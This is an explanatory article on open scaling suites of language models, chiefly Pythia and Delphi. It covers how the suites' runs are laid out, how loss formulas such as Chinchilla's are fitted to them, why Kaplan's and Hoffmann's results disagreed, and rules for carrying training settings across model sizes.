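# Open Scaling Suites: How Pythia, Delphi and Similar Model Families Are Built and What They Show About Scaling

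## What a scaling suite is and the ideas needed to read one

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before it. Developers train one by adjusting a network's many internal values, called parameters, over a large amount of text to improve its predictions. More parameters and more text generally give better predictions, and the gains follow smooth curves that formulas can describe. A scaling suite is a family of language models that one team trains with the same documented recipe at several sizes or compute budgets, so that people can compare the models and measure those curves. In an open scaling suite, the team also publishes the models, usually with their data and code, so that outsiders can take these measurements themselves.

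Pythia is the best-known example. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released it in 2023. Delphi followed in 2026 from Marin, an open project for training language models, which names Pythia as its inspiration. (An unrelated set of tiny story-writing models goes by the name delphi-suite.)

Users can measure how well a single released model performs, but they cannot tell how it would have performed at twice the size or with half the training text. A product family lets them compare several sizes, but size may not be the only difference between the models. A company that offers a small, a medium and a large model has good reason to tune each one separately, with its own mix of data and length of training. If the large model performs best, nobody outside the company can work out how much of its advantage came from size.

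In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) set three requirements for a model family meant for scientific study. The models and their training data must be public. Every model must be trained on the same data in the same order, with copies saved during training, called checkpoints, that researchers can match to the exact text seen so far. The design must also stay consistent across sizes that span several orders of magnitude. The team found no existing family that met all three requirements. In the public families OPT, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, the model with the fewest checkpoints had 2, 8 and 30 respectively, while Pythia has 154 for every model. To keep the design consistent, the team used some choices at every size that it expected to hurt the smaller models.

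### Size, data and compute

Three numbers describe a training run. N is the number of parameters in the model. D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) the model trains on. C is the training compute, counted in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives a rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND, that links training compute (C), the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). To make a prediction, the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, and 6ND for the run.

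The rule is reasonably accurate for one Delphi model, which has 6,701,811,712 parameters and trained on 6,964,117,504 tokens. The rule gives 2.8 × 10^20 FLOPs, while Marin lists the run at 3 × 10^20. The rule leaves out the arithmetic of attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. The amount of this arithmetic grows with the length of text the model reads at once, and for this model it is about large enough to explain the difference.

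N can be counted with or without a model's embeddings, the pair of lookup tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers and back. Kaplan and colleagues left them out because the trends came out cleaner without them. The choice hardly matters for big models, but it matters a lot for small ones. The Pythia model with 70 million parameters in its name has only 18.9 million outside its embeddings. Plotting Pythia's results against the sizes in the model names therefore gives a different curve from plotting them against the counts without embeddings, which Biderman and colleagues recommend for most analyses.

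### Loss, and a formula for it

The usual measure of a language model's quality is its loss, which is its average surprise over many tokens of real text, so lower is better. The model assigns each token a probability p based on the text before it, and its surprise at that token is −ln p, measured in nats. A token given a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one given 1% has a surprise of 4.61 nats. *Delphi 1e22 (9.7B)*, an online demonstration that colours any text by a Delphi model's surprise, reaches full red at that level. A loss of 2.3 nats corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 10% for the correct token.

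Losses from different suites can't be compared directly, because they depend on the test text and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer that produces longer tokens tends to give a higher loss, since longer tokens are harder to guess. If a Pythia model and a Delphi model both have a loss of 2.5, readers can conclude very little from the match unless the losses were measured on the same text and adjusted for the difference in tokenizers.

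Within one suite, loss tends to fall as a power law. Each doubling of N, say, multiplies some quantity by the same factor, wherever on the curve the doubling happens. The most common formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a paper from DeepMind:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is not fully predictable. The formula approaches E as N and D increase but never goes below it. A/N^α is the loss added by the network's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training it on a finite amount of text. The exponents α and β set how fast each of these terms shrinks.

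Hoffmann and colleagues fitted E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 to their own runs. Later researchers have disputed the details of that fit, but the values are good enough for an illustration. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the size penalty is 0.354 and the data penalty is 0.536, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.354 + 0.536 = 2.580. If the data stays at 20 billion tokens, a bigger model can reduce only the size penalty, so the predicted loss cannot fall below about 2.23.

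The run costs 6ND = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs, and the same compute could have gone into other combinations:

| Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40 billion | 0.448 | 0.442 | 2.580 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.354 | 0.536 | 2.580 |
| 4 billion | 5 billion | 0.221 | 0.790 | 2.701 |

An IsoFLOP curve plots loss against model size at one fixed compute budget. The curve is shaped like a valley, and its lowest point marks the compute-optimal model size for that budget. With these constants, the minimum is near 0.7 billion parameters, at a loss of about 2.575. The curve is quite flat around the minimum, so halving or doubling the model size from there raises the loss only slightly. The 4-billion-parameter model has a noticeably higher loss because the budget leaves it with too little training data.

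A scaling fit should include E, even though a plain power law without it gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits the losses of six Pythia models both with and without a constant term. Leaving the constant out changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two and makes the fit's mean squared error almost ten times worse. The design of a suite also limits what researchers can learn from it. All the Pythia models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so B/D^β is the same for every finished model and can't be separated from E using their final losses alone.

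### Kaplan's advice and Chinchilla's

Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, gave the first influential answer to how a developer should split a compute budget. They recommended putting most of any increase into size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27, and stopping training well before the model had learned all it could. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model more than five times larger on less than twice the data. Developers then built models that seem to follow this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later trained over 400 models and concluded that N and D should grow in step, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They attributed the disagreement partly to Kaplan's use of one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length.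 To test their conclusion, they trained a model called Chinchilla with Gopher's compute budget, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every benchmark, scoring 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test.

Chinchilla's advice is now summarised as a rough rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the original data, questions the confidence intervals behind the fit. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the rule minimises training loss for a fixed training budget and does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who expect heavy use will therefore often overtrain, meaning that they train a smaller model on well over 20 tokens per parameter because it will be cheaper to run.

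### What closed laboratories publish

The companies that train the largest models also run scaling experiments, but they have presented the results in ways that are hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes one such experiment. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI trained much smaller models by the same methods, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to their losses, where C is compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the team used this curve to predict its final loss very accurately, without using any partial results from the run.

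A graph shows the small models and the fitted line, with GPT-4 on the line. But the horizontal axis gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and the test text came from OpenAI's private code. OpenAI did not publish the values of a, b or c. It also withheld the model's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Readers learned something useful, that one laboratory could forecast one loss across four orders of magnitude of compute, but they could not refit the curve, try a different formula, or find out how many other forecasts had missed.

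Meta published much more detail a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes scaling runs from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOPs, with models from 40 million to 16 billion parameters, and gives the learning rates, batch sizes and schedule. It also shows the IsoFLOP curves and gives a fitted rule for the best number of training tokens at a budget of C FLOPs, 0.29 × C^0.53. Meta used this rule to calculate that the best model for a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens, about 41 tokens per parameter. It trained a flagship model with 405 billion parameters.

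Meta published the losses only as dots in a figure, which makes its rule hard to check. Putting the budget back into the printed rule gives about 10.5 trillion tokens, far short of 16.55 trillion. The most likely cause is rounding, because the third decimal of an exponent matters over so long an extrapolation. Using 0.537 instead of 0.53 gives 15.8 trillion. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) recovered the losses by reading the dots' coordinates from the figure's graphics file. Refitting them by Meta's method gave an exponent of 0.5368. They also tried another method, and they argue that Meta's had overestimated the best token count by around 60%. They could make this useful criticism of a very expensive decision only because the figure's format let them extract the coordinates.

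Company researchers have continued to run IsoFLOP experiments since then. Czech and colleagues list studies from Microsoft and Waymo in 2025 and from Meta in 2026. Of the six real experiments they analyzed, only two were used to develop a leading laboratory's flagship model, Chinchilla in 2022 and Llama 3 in 2024. Usable data from such laboratories may therefore still be scarce, though these six are one team's selection, not a survey of every company's releases.

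Researchers reuse published results. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, for example, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws from the losses and test scores of 485 models that other people had trained and released.

### The main open suites

Open suites differ in what they vary. Pythia varies size, and includes a second copy of each model trained on the same data with near-duplicates removed. Delphi varies size and data together along IsoFLOP curves, and adds larger runs to test its predictions. A forecast that Marin registered in advance came within 0.2% of the largest run's final loss. Before Delphi, Marin released a set of IsoFLOP models for each of three datasets. *Gemstones* mainly varies the network's shape, with models in many combinations of width and depth. Open-sci-ref 0.01, which OpenEuroLLM (2025) released with the Open-sci group, repeats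 the same few sizes on eight datasets so that researchers can rank the datasets. Other families include Cerebras-GPT, from the chip company Cerebras, and DataDecide and the OLMo ladder, both from the Allen Institute for AI.

In the table, the compute figures for Pythia and open-sci-ref come from multiplying out 6ND.

| Suite | Year and builder | Sizes and compute | Data and design | What the builders released |
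|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2023, EleutherAI | 8 sizes, 70M to 12B parameters; about 1 × 10^20 to 2 × 10^22 FLOPs | The Pile, an English collection, with and without near-duplicates; about 300B tokens per model | 16 models with 154 checkpoints each, code, data, and tools to rebuild the exact data order |
| Marin IsoFLOP models | 2025, Marin | 258 models | 88 on Nemotron, 85 on Common Pile, 85 on DCLM | Models |
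| *Gemstones* | 2025, University of Maryland researchers | Up to 2B parameters | Varied widths and depths; some runs also vary learning rate and cooldown | Over 4,000 checkpoints |
| Open-sci-ref 0.01 | 2025, OpenEuroLLM and Open-sci | 0.13B, 0.4B, 1.3B and 1.7B parameters; about 4 × 10^19 to 1 × 10^22 FLOPs | 8 reference datasets; 50B, 300B or 1T tokens | All intermediate checkpoints, logs and code |
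| Delphi | 2026, Marin | Up to 25B parameters and 600B tokens; 3 × 10^18 to 1 × 10^23 FLOPs | Web text, code and mathematics from Nemotron-CC, StarCoderData and ProofPile 2 | Models and checkpoints, repeat runs with different random seeds, code, the data behind each plot, and pipelines that rebuild the training mix |

Delphi's compute budgets cover the full range of Meta's Llama 3 scaling experiments and reach ten times its maximum. Llama 3's flagship model used 380 times as much compute as Delphi's largest run.

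## Choosing which models to train

A team planning a scaling suite has to choose a model size and a number of training tokens for every run. Each run can be plotted as a point, with parameters (N) on one axis and tokens (D) on the other. The arrangement of the points determines what anyone can later learn from the models, and a layout that works well for one question can be nearly useless for another. Pythia's points lie on a line where N rises and D stays constant. Cerebras-GPT's lie on a diagonal, because D rises in proportion to N. Delphi's are spread over an area.

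### The same tokens for every size

Pythia has eight sizes: 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. Every model trained on 299.9 billion tokens in the same order. Biderman and colleagues chose that token count to match GPT-3 and OPT, and five of the eight models also have the same number of non-embedding parameters as an OPT model.

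With D constant, the ratio of tokens to parameters falls from about 4,280 for the smallest model (nearly 16,000 if embeddings don't count) to about 25 for the largest. By the 6ND rule, training compute rises from 1.3 × 10^20 FLOPs for the smallest to 2.2 × 10^22 for the largest.

This layout isolates the effect of size well. Since E and B/D^β are the same for every finished model, any difference in loss has to come from A/N^α. The layout also helps with questions unrelated to loss. If the 12-billion model can reproduce a passage and the 410-million model can't, the reason isn't that the larger model was trained on it more often. The isolation isn't perfect, because the shape of the network also changes. For example, the 1-billion model has fewer layers than the 410-million model (16 versus 24).

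The second copy of each model was trained on the Pile with near-duplicates removed. This deduplicated version has only 207 billion tokens, so the models went through it about one and a half times, while the original Pile was long enough to need no repeats. Comparing the two copies therefore mixes the effect of removing duplicates with that of a partial second pass. Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit from removing duplicates, and no sign that the second pass hurt benchmark scores. Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) evaluated the same models in *Cerebras-GPT* and found that the deduplicated versions had an average advantage of 1.2% on benchmark tasks.

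Pythia is much worse at locating the compute-optimal split between N and D. That takes several models of different sizes with the same compute, and Pythia has only one finished model at each level of compute. The comparison has to come from outside the family. Dey and colleagues trained their own models on the Pile at about 20 tokens per parameter and fitted a curve to the losses, where C is compute in FLOPs:

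L(C) = (C / 5.984 × 10^22)^−0.0737 + 0.5066

Dey and colleagues measured the six Pythia losses in the table, which also shows the values this curve gives for the same compute. Their compute figures are slightly higher than 6ND because they include attention.

| Pythia model | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOPs) | Measured loss | Curve's loss at the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 4,284 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 2.504 | 2.054 |
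| 410M | 731 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 1.971 | 1.849 |
| 1B | 300 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 1.845 | 1.782 |
| 2.8B | 107 | 6.1 × 10^21 | 1.720 | 1.690 |
| 6.9B | 43 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 1.626 | 1.620 |
| 12B | 25 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 1.582 | 1.576 |

The compute used to train the 70-million-parameter model could have trained a model of about 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens, with a far lower loss. The gap nearly disappears for the 12-billion-parameter model, because 300 billion tokens is close to the compute-optimal amount for that size. A scaling law fitted to Pythia's losses against compute would therefore be badly misleading. From the smallest model to the largest, the measured loss falls by 0.92 nats, while the compute-optimal curve falls by only 0.48. Nearly half of Pythia's apparent gain from compute comes from the larger models being less overtrained.

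Pythia's intermediate checkpoints are a poor substitute for shorter training runs. The 1-billion-parameter model had used roughly as much compute after 20 billion tokens as the 70-million-parameter model used in its whole run, but it was still early in a learning-rate schedule meant for 300 billion tokens. A run planned to stop at 20 billion would have lowered its learning rate by then and would probably have reached a lower loss. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of Kaplan's error to the same mismatch between schedule and training length.

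### The same ratio of tokens to parameters

Cerebras-GPT came out in 2023, like Pythia, and its main models also trained on the Pile. It has seven sizes, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the smallest trained on 2.2 billion tokens and the largest on 257.1 billion.

When D is proportional to N, compute grows roughly with the square of N, so the small models take very little compute to train. Cerebras-GPT's 111-million-parameter model used about a sixtieth of the compute of Pythia's 70-million model. The six smaller Cerebras-GPT models together used about a third as much as the 13-billion one, whereas Pythia's seven smaller models together used more than its largest.

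The layout suits a developer who has settled on a ratio and wants to know how much a larger compute budget will lower the loss. Dey and colleagues fitted a curve to their models up to 6.7 billion parameters, and the 13-billion model's final loss was within 0.5% of the curve's prediction. For comparison, they estimated that loss varies by around 0.35% between repeat runs with different random seeds.

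All seven models were trained at 20 tokens per parameter, so comparing them can't show whether that was the right ratio. To test it, Dey and colleagues also trained models of 111 million, 256 million and 590 million parameters at various ratios. The best results fell between 20 and 30 tokens per parameter. Losses hardly changed between 20 and 40, and most of the differences in that range were no larger than the variation between repeat runs.

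A fixed ratio has a deeper problem. If D = kN, the loss formula becomes

L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

Both penalties now depend on N alone. If α and β are equal, the penalties merge into a single term, (A + B/k^α)/N^α, and further runs at the same ratio cannot separate the contributions of A and B. For example, two hypothetical laws could have the same E and both exponents equal to 0.3, with A = 100 and B = 400 in one and A = 200 and B = 154 in the other.

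| Predicted loss above E | A = 100, B = 400 | A = 200, B = 154 |
|---|---|---|
| 1B parameters, 20B tokens | 0.524 | 0.524 |
| 10B parameters, 200B tokens | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| 1B parameters, 200B tokens | 0.362 | 0.462 |
| Compute-optimal tokens per parameter | about 100 | about 0.4 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, the two laws predict the same loss at every model size, so both would fit a family like Cerebras-GPT, which was trained at that ratio, equally well. Their predictions differ by 0.1 nats for a heavily overtrained model, and they imply very different ways to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens.

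Real exponents are close but not exactly equal. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 0.34 and 0.28. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hurts a fit using the condition number, which compares how precisely the data determine the best-determined and worst-determined combinations of A and B. For runs at a single ratio of tokens to parameters, the condition number grows with the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. With a gap of 0.06 and the 14 model sizes they used, it is between 1,000 and 10,000. For a suite trained at a single ratio, they recommend fitting only the merged formula, E + ψ/N^α, where ψ stands for A + B/k^α, and making no claims about how much of the loss is due to model size and how much to data.

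Kricheli and colleagues then turned the result into a test that a team can run before training. A planned layout passes if its ratios are far enough apart to keep the condition number at 100 or below. Of the 24 published layouts they found whose builders had fitted a law in both N and D, 11 passed. Hoffmann's runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed easily. The OLMo ladder, with ratios of 20, 40, 100 and 200, reached about half the required spread. DataDecide uses a single ratio of 100 and so has no spread, though its main purpose is to compare datasets. Most of the layouts that failed missed the target by less than a factor of four, which Kricheli and colleagues think leaves the split between N and D weakly determined but the fit still usable.

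A simple remedy is to train at two widely separated ratios of tokens to parameters. Twenty runs pass the test if half use 20 tokens per parameter and half use 400. Twenty runs divided between 20 and 100 fail, although an exact calculation for the team's ten training sizes gives a condition number of 80. Kricheli and colleagues therefore recommend doing the exact calculation before training.

Their experiments support the theory, at least for very small models. They trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters and compared two layouts. One used twelve ratios bunched between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined each of ten model sizes with each of twelve dataset sizes in a grid. Fits to the grid predicted held-out losses better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. The layout also changed the recommended model size. On Wikipedia text, the bunched runs implied that the best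 model size grows with compute C as C^0.36, while the grid implied C^0.68.

The 97.3% is much weaker evidence than 1,500 independent trials would give, because the comparisons reuse the same training runs and differ mainly in how the fitting program started. In a preliminary experiment with ratios of 10 to 15, the grid won only 19 of 30 comparisons, which is compatible with chance. When Kricheli and colleagues drew subsets of runs from ten public releases, grid-like subsets won just half the time. These results don't affect the proof that one ratio can't separate A from B. It is still unclear how much a full grid gains over a few well-spaced ratios at sizes people care about.

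### A grid of sizes at each compute budget

Delphi has 88 runs. According to *Meta Models* (2026), which uses the suite to test methods for predicting training results, 81 of them have budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. These runs form the grid, which has seven budgets. Marin trained models of different sizes at each budget, between eleven and twelve on average. The other seven runs are larger, and Marin left them out of the fit so it could test its predictions on them.

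The grids behind Chinchilla and Llama 3 had more runs and reached larger compute budgets than Marin's. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) counts 123 Chinchilla runs at nine budgets up to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, and 133 Llama 3 runs at ten budgets up to 10^22. Marin capped its grid at a much smaller budget and used most of its compute for the test runs. Even if all 81 grid runs had used the largest grid budget, together they would have used less than a third as much compute as Delphi's biggest run.

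Many of the grid's models use compute inefficiently by design. One has 6.7 billion parameters but was trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one token per parameter. A developer who wanted a good model for 3 × 10^20 FLOPs would not train it. The next table shows why the suite includes it. The table uses Hoffmann's constants, although Delphi's own will differ somewhat. For this run's compute, it uses the 6ND estimate of 2.8 × 10^20 FLOPs.

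| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 billion | 292 billion | 1,823 | 0.660 | 0.253 | 2.603 |
| 1 billion | 46.7 billion | 47 | 0.354 | 0.423 | 2.467 |
| 2 billion | 23.3 billion | 12 | 0.280 | 0.513 | 2.483 |
| 6.7 billion | 7 billion | 1 | 0.185 | 0.720 | 2.596 |

The best size under these constants is about 1 billion parameters. A team that trained only models close to that size, between 1 and 2 billion, would see losses that differ by 0.016 nats. That is about twice the variation that Dey and colleagues found between repeat runs, so an unlucky seed could easily shift the apparent minimum. The 6.7-billion model should come out 0.13 nats worse than the best, a difference far too large to be noise. Together with a similarly poor model on the small side, it shows how loss rises on both sides of the minimum,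 which locates the minimum much better than a cluster of nearly equal losses would.

The poor runs also help to separate the effect of model size from the effect of data, which runs at a fixed ratio can't do. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's avoidable loss comes mostly from lack of data, so its result mainly helps to estimate B and β, while a very small model trained on a lot of text mainly helps to estimate A and α. A grid built from fixed budgets contains both kinds of run at every budget, which is why such grids can pass the test that Kricheli and colleagues devised.

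At the three largest budgets, Marin trained only one model size per budget instead of continuing the grid, using the size that its fit to the grid had predicted to be best. It trained three models at 10^21 FLOPs and three at 10^22, each set differing only in random seed, and a single model at 10^23. The *Delphi 1e22 (9.7B)* model trained on 160 billion tokens, or 16 per parameter. Marin lists the largest model at 24.96 billion parameters and 628 billion tokens, or 25 per parameter. It presumably used one size to save compute, since training ten sizes at 10^23 FLOPs would have taken ten times as much as training one. These runs can show whether a model of the chosen size reaches the forecast loss, but without models of other sizes at the same budget, they can't show that the chosen size was the best one.

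Researchers have started to benchmark methods of choosing small runs and fitting their results. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) scores these methods by the distance between the logarithms of the predicted and true best sizes, and tracks how this error changes with the compute used for the small runs.

### Fixed tokens or a fixed ratio for forecasting

Some developers already know the size and token count of the large run they want and only need to forecast its loss. They may not need a grid, because they don't have to separate A from B. They could train smaller models on the same number of tokens as the target, as in Pythia, or on the same number of tokens per parameter, as in Cerebras-GPT. In July 2026, Stella Biderman, the first author of the Pythia paper, asked which approach predicts better and said she had found no evidence either way.

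*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) describes small runs that keep the large run's ratio of tokens to parameters as the most widely adopted approach in large-scale language model development. Compute savings may explain much of this. For a target like Delphi's largest run, a model a tenth of the size needs about 10^22 FLOPs to train on all 628 billion tokens, but about 10^21 if it keeps the ratio. For a model a hundredth of the size, keeping the ratio cuts compute by a factor of a hundred.

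The argument for fixed tokens is that only model size changes between the small runs and the target. The data penalty stays the same, whatever its true form, and so does any effect of repeated text. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the model-size and data penalties change together, and the forecast assumes that their sum will keep following a single smooth curve. Either layout would work if the standard formula were exactly right, so the choice depends on which layout is less affected by the formula's errors.

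Dey and colleagues offer one piece of evidence for the ratio. They plotted average benchmark accuracy against model size on logarithmic axes, and the Cerebras-GPT models stayed on a straight line, while the Pythia and OPT models, which have fixed token counts, curved away from it. But a curve is expected when the token count D is fixed, because loss levels off at E + B/D^β as models grow. A forecaster can allow for that by including a constant in the fit.

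Pythia's published losses allow a rough check. A power law with a constant term, fitted to the losses of the 410-million, 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion models with embeddings excluded from model size, predicts a loss of 1.579 for the 12-billion model. Using the 1-billion, 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion models instead gives 1.573. The measured loss was 1.582, so the errors are about 0.2% and 0.6%, close to the error of up to 0.5% in the Cerebras-GPT forecast. This is only weak evidence that the two suites forecast equally well, because both forecasts extrapolate to less than four times the compute of the largest model in the fit, and they predict different targets.

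Kricheli and colleagues did not test a fixed token count against a fixed ratio, but their experiments bear on the question indirectly. Their grid's advantage shrank when the held-out models lay just beyond the bunched layout's ratios, and it vanished on two of the five datasets. Runs near the target's ratio may therefore be enough when only the target's loss matters. A fair test would spend equal compute on small runs of each kind and compare their forecasts for the same large run. It would need several large runs, because errors of a few tenths of a percent are no bigger than the variation between random seeds.

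## Keeping one recipe comparable across sizes

A team building a scaling suite applies one recipe at every size, but it can't use identical settings. At each training step, the program takes a batch of text, works out which way to move each parameter to lower the loss on that text, and moves it a little. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move, the batch size sets how much text each step uses, and weight decay pulls the parameters slightly towards zero. The best values depend on the network's width and depth and on the length of training. A learning rate that suits a 100-million-parameter model is usually much too high for a 10-billion-parameter one. If a team used it for both, the larger model's loss would reflect the bad setting as well as the size.

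Even a small error of this kind can distort a fit. Suppose three well-tuned models, trained with 10^18, 10^20 and 10^22 FLOPs, reach losses of 3.20, 2.60 and 2.30. The table shows how a fitted power law with a constant term would change if one of the three were badly tuned.

| Losses used in the fit | Fitted irreducible loss | Forecast for 10^24 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| 3.20, 2.60, 2.30 (all well tuned) | 2.00 | 2.15 |
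| 3.20, 2.60, 2.35 (largest model 0.05 too high) | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| 3.25, 2.60, 2.30 (smallest model 0.05 too high) | 2.04 | 2.16 |

An error of 0.05 in the largest model bends the curve upwards and makes the forecast wrong by roughly 0.1. The same error in the smallest model barely changes the forecast here, but small models are often off by far more than 0.05.

### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

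Badly tuned small models explain much of the best-known disagreement about scaling. Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing model size as C^0.73, where C is training compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent close to 0.5. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result, then changed one choice at a time until the result matched Hoffmann's. The experiments used 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and two web datasets. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

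| Setup | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Best size at Chinchilla's compute (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's choices | 0.835 | 0.864 | 3 trillion |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 | 787 billion |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 0.603 | 292 billion |
| Tune the optimizer for each size | 0.497 | 0.518 | 77 billion |

The starting exponents are above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had already adjusted that figure for batch size. Their unadjusted exponent was 0.88. Porian and colleagues also reproduced the adjusted figure, getting 0.717.

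The change in the second row affects how compute is counted. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N, and their compute estimates also omitted the output layer, which turns the network's final state into a probability for every token. This omission understates compute by about 10% for the largest models in the experiment and about 90% for the smallest.

Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate climbs from zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. At small compute budgets, a model of the best size would have finished training before warmup ended. Training past warmup on the same budget required a smaller model and more tokens than would otherwise have been best. The estimated best size was therefore too small at low budgets and rose too steeply as the budget grew. Porian and colleagues fixed this by warming up each model for as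 many tokens as it has parameters.

The last change concerns the optimizer, which uses gradients to update the parameters. Kaplan used batches of about half a million tokens at every model size, so a compute-optimal small model trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues tried many combinations of batch size and learning rate on models of up to 108 million parameters and fitted rules to the best ones. The best learning rate fell with parameter count N as N^−0.36, or by about a fifth for each doubling of N, and the best batch size rose as N^0.70. At small batch sizes, they also had to make the optimizer average squared gradients over more steps.

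The mismatched learning-rate schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues blamed had little effect on the exponent. When Porian and colleagues added a properly timed decay to the setup in the third row, the exponent on RefinedWeb fell only from 0.602 to 0.571. The setup in the last row reaches 0.497 without decay. Decay does lower the loss, and by more at larger budgets, so suite builders still have good reason to use it.

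The experiments are small, mostly under 3 × 10^19 FLOPs, and the tuning covered only models trained at 20 tokens per parameter. But they show that the problem was concentrated at the smallest budgets, where shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats. Both changes made little difference at the largest budgets. After tuning, a power law with a constant term fitted the losses and extrapolated well, while the same formula extrapolated poorly from the untuned runs. The tuning took 2.0 × 10^20 FLOPs, more than the 1.5 × 10^20 used for the runs behind each fit at a constant learning rate. *Gemstones* includes runs with altered learning rates, so other researchers can check how much the learning rate changes a fitted scaling law.

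### Rules for carrying settings to larger models

Hyperparameter transfer means tuning hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that training does not adjust) on a small model and using a rule to convert them for larger ones. The best-known rules, called μP, cover changes in a network's width. Adam, the most common optimizer, moves every entry of a weight matrix by a similar amount at each step, whatever the size of the gradient. In a network twice as wide, each output adds up twice as many of these changes, so halving the learning rate keeps their total effect about the same.

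Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, extended such rules to depth, batch size and training length. They work at Apple and call their version Complete(d)P. For the weight matrices inside the network, trained with AdamW (Adam with weight decay), its main rules are:

| What doubles | Learning rate | Weight decay |
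|---|---|---|
| Width | Halve | Double |
| Depth | No change | No change |
| Batch size | Multiply by 1.41 | Multiply by 1.41 |
| Training tokens | Divide by 1.41 | Divide by 1.41 |

The depth row is for models in which doubling the number of layers also halves each layer's contribution to the running total. A milder version divides the contribution by 1.41 instead and lowers the learning rate by the same factor. Settings transferred about equally well under both. Together, the batch and token rules imply that the learning rate should be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, which is the number of tokens divided by the batch size.

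Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the rules by training models at a range of learning rates and checking whether the best rate was still best after conversion. It was for changes in width, depth and batch size, and the square-root rule for training length matched the measured optima almost perfectly. They used one dataset and one schedule, a cosine decay, and they warn that the rule for training length may change with the schedule.

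Their largest speedups came from a different experiment, in which they tuned settings separately for 13 component types. At 50 million parameters, a model with one shared set of values needed 2.3 times as much training to match the separately tuned model. When they carried both sets of values to 1.3 billion parameters and 420 times the compute, the advantage shrank to roughly 30%. They could not tell whether the transfer was imperfect or larger models gain less from separate tuning. Delphi's recipe lists only two reference learning rates, so it relies on the simpler result that shared settings transfer.

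Other research is less encouraging about universal rules. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* finds that μP improves learning rate transfer for several newer optimizers but can still be significantly off at finite widths. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) studies the quantity B/(ηλD), where B is the batch size, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the number of training tokens. This is roughly the share of a training run over which the weights average their past updates. Complete(d)P's rules for batch size and tokens hold this share constant, but *Power Lines* finds that the best share changes with the number of tokens per parameter, following a power law. This effect matters for an IsoFLOP grid, where the ratio of tokens to parameters varies widely even among models with the same compute budget, but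 not for a suite that fixes the ratio, like Cerebras-GPT.

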